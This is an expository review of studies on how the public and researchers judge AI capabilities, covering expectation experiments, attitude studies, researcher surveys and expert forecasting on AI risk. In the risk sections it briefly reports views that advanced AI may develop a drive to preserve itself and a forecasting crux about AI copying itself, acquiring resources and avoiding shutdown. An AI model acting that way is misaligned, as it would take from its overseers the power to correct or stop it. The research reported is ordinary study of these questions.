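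It was sensible for participants to start by assuming that AI would struggle with what people find hard, because AI models learn from human data. The assumption could also be a good guess elsewhere, since the lack of any relationship between human difficulty and AI performance applies to one version of ChatGPT on school mathematics. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, for instance, models did worse as the puzzle got longer, as most people would expect.

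### Generalising from one answer to another

People rarely test a chatbot on everything they might use it for. They try a few questions and guess how well it will answer others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

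People did not change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, but the changes they did make followed a pattern. A failure on a chemistry question lowered expectations for a question about metabolism, but an answer about a television comedy did not affect expectations for arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates. Given one pair of each kind, BERT could tell them apart 81% of the time. It predicted that people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

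These habits can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon learns to give it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people usually learn first. Its user sees some impressive answers and trusts it with all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, the first user gets no wrong answers, while a third of the second user's answers are wrong.

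To see whether this happens with real models, they scored how well people's expectations would match the answers of eight language models:

score for one question = *yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

In this formula, *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's confidence that it will, and *α* is how much a wrong answer matters. The final score is an average, adjusted to lie between 0 and 1. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 scored highest, with 0.569. When a wrong answer mattered 99 times as much as a right one, as it might for someone who acts on medical advice only if they are 99% sure it is correct, GPT-4 scored lowest, with 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest, with 0.392.

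Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A stronger model gives more correct answers, and each correct answer can raise people's confidence in others that turn out to be wrong. In one case, people who saw a model correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, which it then got wrong.

The reversal is small. At the 99-to-1 weighting, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people are about the questions a model gets wrong. Judging from the scores, this confidence was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and differed by only one or two percentage points. These figures are also BERT's estimates of what people would believe, based on 500 pairs of questions, not the beliefs of people who had used the models. It is safer to conclude that people were about as bad at anticipating GPT-4's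 mistakes as those of a far weaker model.

### Expecting AI to be good at everything

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then learned the real scores. For each topic, the researchers chose language models that were about as accurate as the human partners, so a participant who judged only by results would have rated both kinds of partner about equally.

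Participants who never saw the scores expected a human partner to beat them by 0.8 points out of 12 and an AI partner to beat them by 3.0. They also expected the AI's scores to vary less from topic to topic. People who did see the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets. But after 16 sets, they still rated an accurate AI partner about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

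The expectation that AI will be equally good at everything is almost the opposite of jagged intelligence. It also fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found, because someone who thinks AI has one high level of ability will expect it to do well in every subject. The study took place in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. People who have since seen chatbots make strange mistakes may expect more variation.

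People expect AI to be weaker where they think emotion matters. In two studies in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants saw AI as guided by reason and humans by emotion. In three studies in *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence* (Oliveira, Brands and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read short written impressions of someone's behaviour and estimated how likely it was that AI had written each one. In the first and third studies, participants thought AI was more likely to have written impressions of someone's competence than of their morality. In the second and largest study, this held only for impressions of good behaviour. The pattern was the same whether AI had written all the impressions, as in the first two studies, or people had, as in the third.

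Beliefs about AI can also change within minutes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 American adults without expert knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three videos, each less than five minutes long. All three videos gave the same basic explanation of how language models learn. One then presented the models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as possible companions with intentions of their own.

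Participants then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who had seen the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected other attitudes, such as trust, but not beliefs about mental capacities. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people. In that study, people who had seen the machine video were also less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

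Because the study assigned videos at random, the companion message must have caused the difference in ratings. The study does not show how long the effect lasts, but it suggests that some differences in how people view AI come from what they have recently heard about it rather than from a settled view of the mind.

Using a chatbot may also affect whether people think it is conscious. In a survey of 300 Americans that the University of Waterloo describes, people who used ChatGPT more were more likely to think it was conscious. But people who already thought so may have been more inclined to use it.

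### Judging the logic of an AI text

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked why people who see the same AI performance disagree about whether machines can think. They suspected that people's existing opinions were responsible.

In one study, 129 students at a Chinese university read two passages about why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills. The passages came from two versions of one student's paper. Wenxin Yiyan, an AI system from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote the first version, and the student wrote the second. Readers rated the logic of each passage from 1 to 5 and gave their reasons. They then described their opinion of AI writing and guessed which passage the AI wrote. Before reading the passages, 80 of the students had heard a 30-minute lecture on logical argument.

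About nine in ten readers identified the AI passage. Cun and colleagues later repeated the ratings with a new group of students and analysed the answers of 204 of them.

| Readers | AI passage | Student's passage | Rated AI lower | Rated both equal | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With lecture (80) | 3.46 | 3.78 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| Without lecture (49) | 3.56 | 4.20 | 53% | 31% | 16% |
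| Questionnaire (204) | 3.36 | 3.60 | 50% | 18% | 32% |

The lecture did not seem to change opinions of the AI passage. Readers who had heard the lecture scored the student's passage lower than the other readers did and criticised its reasoning more. But they were undergraduates in writing classes, while the others were master's students, so the lecture may not explain the difference.

Cun and colleagues also interpreted the reasons people gave as a sign of bias. Readers who preferred one passage mostly praised it and criticised the other. In the group with the lecture, 82% of those who preferred the student's passage had only good things to say about it, while 60% of those who preferred the AI passage had only bad things to say about the student's. This pattern fits biased assimilation, but it could also appear without bias, because anyone who gives a passage a low mark will naturally list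 its faults. To show bias, the researchers would need evidence that readers already had an opinion of AI and that this opinion produced the mark.

The questionnaire was meant to supply that evidence. After rating the two passages, participants said how far they agreed with 23 statements about AI writing, which covered its logic, efficiency, style and creativity as well as general attitudes to it. One statement about logic was that AI writing often lacks depth in its reasoning. Participants' opinions about logic were most clearly related to their ratings, and their opinions about efficiency were more weakly related. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's views of AI's reasoning influence their ratings.

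The published averages make that conclusion hard to accept. People who rated the AI passage lower had an average logic score of 3.76, while those who rated it higher averaged 3.46. When Cun and colleagues compare frequent and occasional users of AI, they treat a higher logic score as a better opinion of AI. If it means the same here, people with a better opinion of AI's logic rated the AI passage lower, the reverse of what Cun and colleagues expected. The averages would fit their conclusion if a high score meant a poor opinion, but they do not explain how they scored statements critical of AI.

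The design has other limits. The researchers used only one pair of passages, which they chose because the two differed. The AI passage was clear and well organised but lacked specific evidence and cited invented studies, while the student's was vivid but opinionated and weak in its reasoning. The study had no independent measure of quality, so the 55% and 53% who rated the AI passage lower may have been right. Readers gave their opinions of AI after rating the passages, so a dull passage that they took to be AI's work could have lowered those opinions.

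A study could solve most of these problems by giving everyone the same text and telling a random half of them that AI wrote it. Any difference in the ratings would then come from what readers believed about the author.

### Whether beliefs about the human mind affect the judgement

The experiments with mathematics questions, trivia, benchmark tasks, the videos and the two passages measured what people believe about AI. Berent; Forstmann and Burgmer; Metzgar and colleagues; and Cruz and Mata measured what people believe about human minds. To connect these beliefs, researchers have to measure or change someone's view of the human mind and then see how that person judges AI.

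In *Defending humankind* (2023), Millet, Buehler and colleagues report four experiments with 1,708 people on how they judge art labeled as AI's work. Participants evaluated two artworks, and the researchers decided at random which one to label as AI's and which as a person's, according to Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Artworks created by AI are considered as less creative*. People liked the same artwork less, considered it less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it. The effect was stronger among people who believed that creativity is uniquely human.

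So people's beliefs about what sets humans apart were related to how they judged identical work. This is better evidence than the comparison of two passages, because the quality of the art could not explain the difference. But the researchers did not assign the belief about creativity at random, and people who hold it may also dislike AI for other reasons. Liking a painting also differs from judging what a system can do. People may reasonably care who made a painting, but whether a proof is correct does not depend on who wrote it.

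In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's views by randomly assigning 200 participants to watch a professor argue either that robots could have conscious minds or that they could not. The first video used physicalism to explain the mind as brain processes that a machine could reproduce, while the second used dualism to present the mind as partly non-physical. Participants then wrote down why the arguments were probably true.

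On a scale from 0 to 10, belief that robots could eventually have conscious minds averaged 6.36 after the physicalist video and 3.02 after the dualist one. People who saw the physicalist video also felt more comfortable shopping in a store with a robot employee (5.11 compared with 3.88) and were more interested in having the robot as a companion (3.50 compared with 1.87). An argument about the mind can therefore change how people feel about a machine, at least for a few minutes. But the researchers did not ask participants what the robot could do, and participants who had just defended an argument in writing may have felt obliged to give answers consistent with it.

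Another of their experiments dealt more directly with ability. The 201 participants saw a photograph of a woman who worked in a health store. Half read that she was a robot, indistinguishable from a human, that could do everything human employees can do at work. They rated the robot's service 5.27 out of 10, while the other half rated the human's service 6.83. The rating combined answers about whether the employee could provide effective customer service, comfort, and willingness to visit the store, so it does not show whether participants doubted the robot's ability or just preferred a person. The robot also scored far lower for qualities such as consciousness, empathy and having a soul (1.72 compared with 7.01), and people who gave lower scores for these qualities tended to rate the service lower.

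Religion may also be linked to how people judge AI. *God or the machine* (2026) found that more religious people had more negative attitudes towards AI, and examined whether the belief that God created humans in his own image helps explain this. But a negative attitude does not show how a person would interpret an AI's test score, because someone can dislike or fear AI precisely because they think it is highly capable.

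The Collective Intelligence Project noticed that people who disagree about whether AI is conscious use different kinds of evidence. Those who think it is conscious describe what it did, such as asking unprompted questions. Sceptics seldom discuss its behaviour and instead say that a machine can't be conscious, as in "It is just a bot." This would be expected if beliefs about minds governed how people read AI results. But the observation is only about consciousness, and the reasons people gave may not be what convinced them.

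None of these studies measured people's views of the human mind and then asked them to interpret a capability result. Santoro and Monin studied the reverse, whether news about AI affects beliefs about people. To fill this gap, an experiment could measure belief in dualism and belief in physicalism, which Forstmann and Burgmer recommend treating separately, and then show all participants the same solution to a hard problem. Half would read that a person had found it, and half that an AI system had. All participants would then estimate what else the solver could do and how likely a solver without real understanding would be to find the same solution.

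The last estimate matters most because it is the one readers A and B disagreed on about the exam. If dualists and physicalists gave similar estimates for a human solver but different ones for an AI solver, their views of the mind would probably be affecting how they read the result. Randomly assigning participants to watch videos like those of De Freitas and colleagues beforehand would help show whether those views were the cause.

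## What researchers believe about intelligence and how they judge AI

Researchers know far more than the public about how AI systems work, but they too disagree about what the systems can do. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in language technology, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics, neuroscience and other fields. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers answered questions about what intelligence is and whether language models have it.

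### What researchers mean by intelligence

Respondents saw ten criteria and chose the ones that mattered to their own use of the word "intelligence". They also chose the ones that current language models lacked. These are seven of the ten:

| Criterion | Important for intelligence | Lacking in current models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
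| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar kinds of problem | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Having a body | 23% | 53% |

Only 29% of respondents agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 40% expected similar future systems to be. More called ants intelligent than said the same of language models. These figures are dated, because the survey closed before most of the results that people are debating in late 2026.

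Researchers' choice of criteria for intelligence did not differ significantly between fields or between universities and industry, but their judgements of current models varied with career stage and field. About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers called the models intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. By field, the figures were about 45% for cognitive scientists, 27% for those who gave their field as AI and 14% for computational linguists.

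Different definitions of intelligence therefore do not seem to explain why these groups judged the models differently. Like readers A and B with their exam, the respondents mostly shared a standard and disagreed about whether the models met it. But they may still have disagreed about what reasoning involves. The survey defined it only as logical inference of various kinds and had no question about how human reasoning works. A researcher who thinks that inference requires rules with variables, as Marcus does, could choose reasoning, and so could one who thinks that a trained network can make inferences without such rules.

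Only 16.2% of respondents had creating intelligent technology as a research goal. They were more likely than the others to call current models intelligent, but the association was modest, at 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since 29% of all respondents called the models intelligent, the gap between the two groups could be at most about 26 percentage points, such as 50% of those with this goal and 25% of the rest.

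### The split over understanding in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) asked more directly about language in an earlier survey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*. They surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language technology, in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release.

Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that, with enough data and computing power, a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Half thought that some important practical problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as diagrams of a sentence's grammar.

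People who thought that a text-only model could understand language were somewhat less likely to think that explicit structure was necessary (a correlation of −0.38). If both questions had been yes-or-no and the answers evenly split, a correlation of that size would mean that 31% of those who considered structure necessary thought such a model could understand language, compared with 69% of those who did not. People who thought a text-only model could understand language were also more likely to see recent progress as a step towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42).

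Michael and colleagues call these positions "LM optimist" and "LM pessimist" but warn against sorting people into two camps. The main pattern they found, a range from enthusiasm for larger models to doubt about them, accounted for only 11.7% of the variation in answers.

The correlation also doesn't show a link between beliefs about the human mind and judgements of AI, because the statement about linguistic structure is about what engineers will need. Someone can believe both that people use grammatical rules in their heads and that a machine can do without them.

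Only 36% of respondents agreed that text-only tests could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some researchers apparently thought that a text-only model could understand language but that no text-only test could measure how well. They would not have taken a high score on a reading benchmark as proof that a model understood language well.

The closest later comparison comes from Højer and colleagues, who found that only about a third of their respondents said current models lack understanding. They interpret this as a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is weak because the earlier survey asked what some model could do in principle, while the later one asked what existing models lack. Respondents who left a box empty also did not necessarily think that models had that ability. For example, 47% did not list a body among the things that language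 models lack, but presumably few of them thought that ChatGPT had one.

### Why experts disagree about risk

Researchers have studied expert disagreement about the dangers of AI more closely than disagreement about test scores. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people who worked on AI and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

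The survey respondents' answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that humans could always switch them off, and that others exaggerated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the statement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, while academics averaged 2.93. But the survey reached only about ten safety researchers, most of them through the fellowship programme that funded it.

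The less concerned respondents also knew less about research on AI safety. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them.

His own experiment gives little support to this suggestion. He randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that did not mention AGI or human extinction. Participants' views hardly changed, whichever text they read. Five minutes of reading is far less exposure than years of study, so the suggestion may still be right. But people who already worry about AI probably also read more about its dangers, which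 would produce the same correlation.

None of the nine statements was about the human mind. The closest was that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, and 27% agreed with it.

### What eight weeks of debate changed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tried to find the source of the disagreement about AI risk by having the two sides work together. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which ran in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

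The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. For each possible event before 2030, they estimated how likely it was and what they would believe about the risk if it did or did not happen. The question that would bring the groups closest together was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, the estimates were as follows:

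| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Finding the abilities would push Yael and Blake further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. Not finding them would bring the two closer. Their combined estimate of the chance of finding the abilities was about 22%, so learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between them by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%.

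Most of the disagreement therefore did not depend on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030. The 5% covers only one question, though, and the answers to several questions together might explain more of the disagreement. The project did not measure how much of the remaining disagreement came from deeper assumptions.

It did identify some of those assumptions. The sceptics tended to think the world changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

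Neither set of assumptions is a theory of how people think. The groups also largely agreed about what machines would be able to do. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

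Beliefs about the mind came up in participants' comments. One sceptic expected AI to need new concepts, including a notion of causality, to get from "pattern matching" to sentience. Two others said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as humans do. A concerned participant thought current models work enough like the human mind that adding machinery for planning, and perhaps more senses, might produce something close to a person. These comments resemble the middle view and the view of the mind as a biological computer, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure how much such beliefs influenced the estimates.

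Participants expected impressive capability results to make little difference. By their estimates, AI solving new mathematical problems would widen the gap between a typical pair by about 1.6%, so the proofs of autumn 2026 would probably not have reconciled them.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also checked whether people who make better short-term predictions hold different views about the long term. In its 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, weapons and other subjects. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. AI experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters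 9.7%.

The AI experts, who had been more worried about extinction, therefore did better on these questions. But accuracy on all 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Many of those questions were not about AI, so this result is weak evidence about whether the people who predicted AI progress best were also the most worried.

### How beliefs enter before there is a score

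Researchers also write the tests, so their beliefs about intelligence can affect a result before anyone interprets it. BIG-bench is a benchmark to which anyone could contribute a task. Its name is short for "Beyond the Imitation Game", after Turing's name for his test. *Toward Next-Gen Language Models* reports that people from 132 institutions took part and that the benchmark grew to more than 200 tasks.

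Kohavi and Weichselbraun (2025), in *Human Tests for Machine Models*, studied how contributors decided what to include. They analysed the project's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss their work, using methods from ethnography (the close study of what people in a community do) and linguistic anthropology. They traced contributors' implicit judgements about what counts as a meaningful test of intelligence. Contributors relied on everyday ideas about language, thinking and intelligence, which Kohavi and Weichselbraun link to widespread *language ideologies*, shared beliefs about what language is and what using it shows about a speaker.

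The task list that Google published illustrates the judgements involved. A task in which a model must decide whether a text is meant as a dark joke has "emotional intelligence" among its keywords, and one in which it must solve cryptic crossword clues has "creativity".

Both labels make sense for people. Someone who recognises a grim remark as a joke has usually worked out what the speaker feels. A model might do the same, or it might have learned how such jokes are usually worded. A reader who takes a high score as evidence of emotional intelligence accepts the contributor's assumption that the task requires the same ability in a machine as in a person. An unstated belief about the mind can weaken a test's construct validity in this way.

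Keywords are weak evidence of what contributors believed, since they also help people search the list. An everyday idea about intelligence can be correct, and a task based on a hunch may still predict useful abilities. A close reading of a repository can show how assumptions get into a benchmark, but not how much the scores would change if the contributors had held different assumptions.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022) argue that AI benchmarks, like intelligence tests for people, set standards for describing and comparing performance, and that choosing those standards is partly an ethical decision even when it looks purely technical. A benchmark that rewards speed and one that rewards caution could rank the same two systems differently, and no fact about the systems would determine which ranking to prefer.

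### What else could explain the correlations

The surveys show that researchers' opinions about AI correlate with their field, career stage and research goals. These correlations could arise because researchers' ideas about intelligence shape their judgements of AI, but they could also have other causes.

Computational linguists may doubt language models because they know more about how the models fail, or because the models don't use the theories that linguists spent years learning. The survey by Højer and colleagues cannot distinguish these explanations. But people in AI were among its most sceptical respondents, which is evidence against the idea that technical knowledge leads to enthusiasm.

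Students may have been more impressed than senior researchers because they used chatbots more. They may also have been less invested in older methods. The survey had no question about how often respondents used language models, so its results can't show whether usage explains the difference.

**Employer's interest.** The surveys give little support to the idea that people think well of AI because their salaries depend on it. In the 2022 survey, people in industry were less likely to believe that private firms had too much influence, but this correlation was only 0.25, and it was the strongest between any personal characteristic and any answer. Working in industry correlated at most weakly (below about 0.2) with believing that models could understand language. In Field's survey, industry professionals were no more confident than academics that existing methods could produce AGI. Neither survey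 looked separately at employees of the leading AI companies or at their shareholders.

AI results can also change what researchers believe about people. An article in Anthropology News describes language researchers rethinking the basic assumptions of their field, and quotes a conference speaker who in June 2023 called using GPT-4 "a religious experience". Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun (2026) write in *Language machines* that language models challenge long-standing assumptions in linguistics because they produce humanlike language without relying on rules. A linguist might conclude from this that people do not need rules either. If the linguist then used that belief to argue that the next model's good score shows humanlike understanding, they would be counting the success of language models twice.

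Researchers' judgement of AI could also shape their research goal. Someone who thinks current models are already intelligent has more reason to work on intelligent machines than someone who thinks the field is on the wrong track.

Survey results also depend on who responds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that researchers who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part, and that the wording of a question can change the results substantially. It cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. Højer and colleagues' sample probably leaned towards people with a particular interest in intelligence, and another 86 people started their survey but didn't finish it.

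### A study that could separate these explanations

A better study would follow the same researchers over time. Before a major model release, it would ask how they think people reason and use language, in questions that do not mention AI. It would also record their training, employer, financial interests and use of AI tools, along with their current opinion of what AI can do. After the release, everyone would see the same results and answer again. The analysis could then use a simple equation:

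opinion of AI afterwards = *a* + *b* × opinion of AI before + *c* × belief about the mind before

If *c* is not zero, researchers who started with the same opinion of AI but different beliefs about the mind had different opinions of AI after seeing the same results. Swapping the two variables in the equation would test whether opinions of AI influence beliefs about the mind. A third factor could still affect both, so the equation should also include each researcher's training, employer and use of AI.

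Experimenters can assign some of these factors at random. They could give half the participants several months of free access to a new model to see whether using it changes their opinions. They could also pay for accurate predictions of how a model will do on unpublished tests. If people at AI companies became less optimistic when money was at stake, their earlier answers probably reflected loyalty or self-interest more than belief. Experimenters can't assign careers at random, but they could question linguistics students before and after their first courses, and researchers before and after they move from a university to a company.

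Before seeing any results, participants should also estimate how likely a model would be to reach a given score without the ability in question. Readers A and B disagreed on this estimate.

Interviews could help explain the estimates. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, and records their reasons as well as their conclusions. The researchers were divided over whether AI will improve itself rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a panel of AI experts repeatedly, and could add questions about human thinking before the next major release.
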